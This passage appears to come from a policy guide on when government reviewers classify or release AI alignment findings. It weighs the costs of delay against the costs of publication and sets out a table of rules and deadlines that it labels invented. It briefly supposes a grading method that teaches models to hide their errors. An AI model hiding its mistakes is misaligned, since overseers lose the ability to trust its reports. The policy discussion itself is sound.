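Wrongly publishing a finding is harder to correct than wrongly withholding one, because officials can rarely make published information secret again. Under the executive order, an agency head must approve the reclassification of each released document as necessary to prevent significant and demonstrable damage. The government must also be able to recover the information without attracting undue attention, which it could not do once people around the world had downloaded a paper.

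This is a good reason to be careful about release, but withholding is not always reversible. Suppose the project learns that a common grading method teaches models to hide errors, and another company plans to start a long training run in six weeks. If officials release the finding after 30 days, the company can change its grading program. If they take 90 days, it may have to repeat weeks of training or release a model with the fault. Publishing the finding at that point would not recover the lost time or undo any harm already done.

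The earlier calculation for a temporary hold assumed that the harm from waiting builds up slowly. If the finding loses all its value in six weeks, a 90-day hold does as much harm as permanent secrecy. Reviewers therefore need to consider when other developers will need the information, as well as how likely it is to help a rival.

Reviewers can often release part of the finding first, such as the rule against penalizing a model for reporting its own errors, while they consider the rest. They could not take back the rule once it was out, but releasing it by mistake would probably do less harm than releasing the complete recipe by mistake.

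Officials may also release information that still meets the test for classification. Clinton's order let an agency head declassify information when the public interest in disclosure outweighed the need for secrecy, and Executive Order 13526 keeps this power for exceptional cases. Officials could use it to release an alignment finding that would help rivals a little but that other developers urgently needed.

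### Sample rules for doubtful items

The rules and deadlines below are invented. They would go in the guide's general section.

| Rule | Situation | What staff do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6a | An item describes misbehavior, and the reviewer cannot identify a classified element in it | Mark it unclassified and send it to the release office | 7 days |
| 6b | An item may contain a method or data that would make models more capable | Protect it as Secret and run a named test to settle the doubt | 20 days |
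| 6c | The test is finished, or 20 days have passed without a clear result | Send the evidence to an original classification authority, who signs a decision | Day 30; without a signed decision, the hold ends |
| 6d | Another developer may need the finding before the hold ends | Send that developer an unclassified warning without the disputed details | 48 hours |
| 6e | The authority classifies the item | Record an expiry event and a backstop date no more than one year away | The day of the decision |

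The reflection training that Gurnee and colleagues used would fall under 6b, and the named test could be to train a public model the same way, using advice on mathematics. A sharp rise in the model's mathematics score would be evidence for classifying the method, and no rise would support release under 4c. If the result was unclear, such as a two-point rise that could be chance, the authority would have to decide by day 30 whether the remaining doubt was significant.
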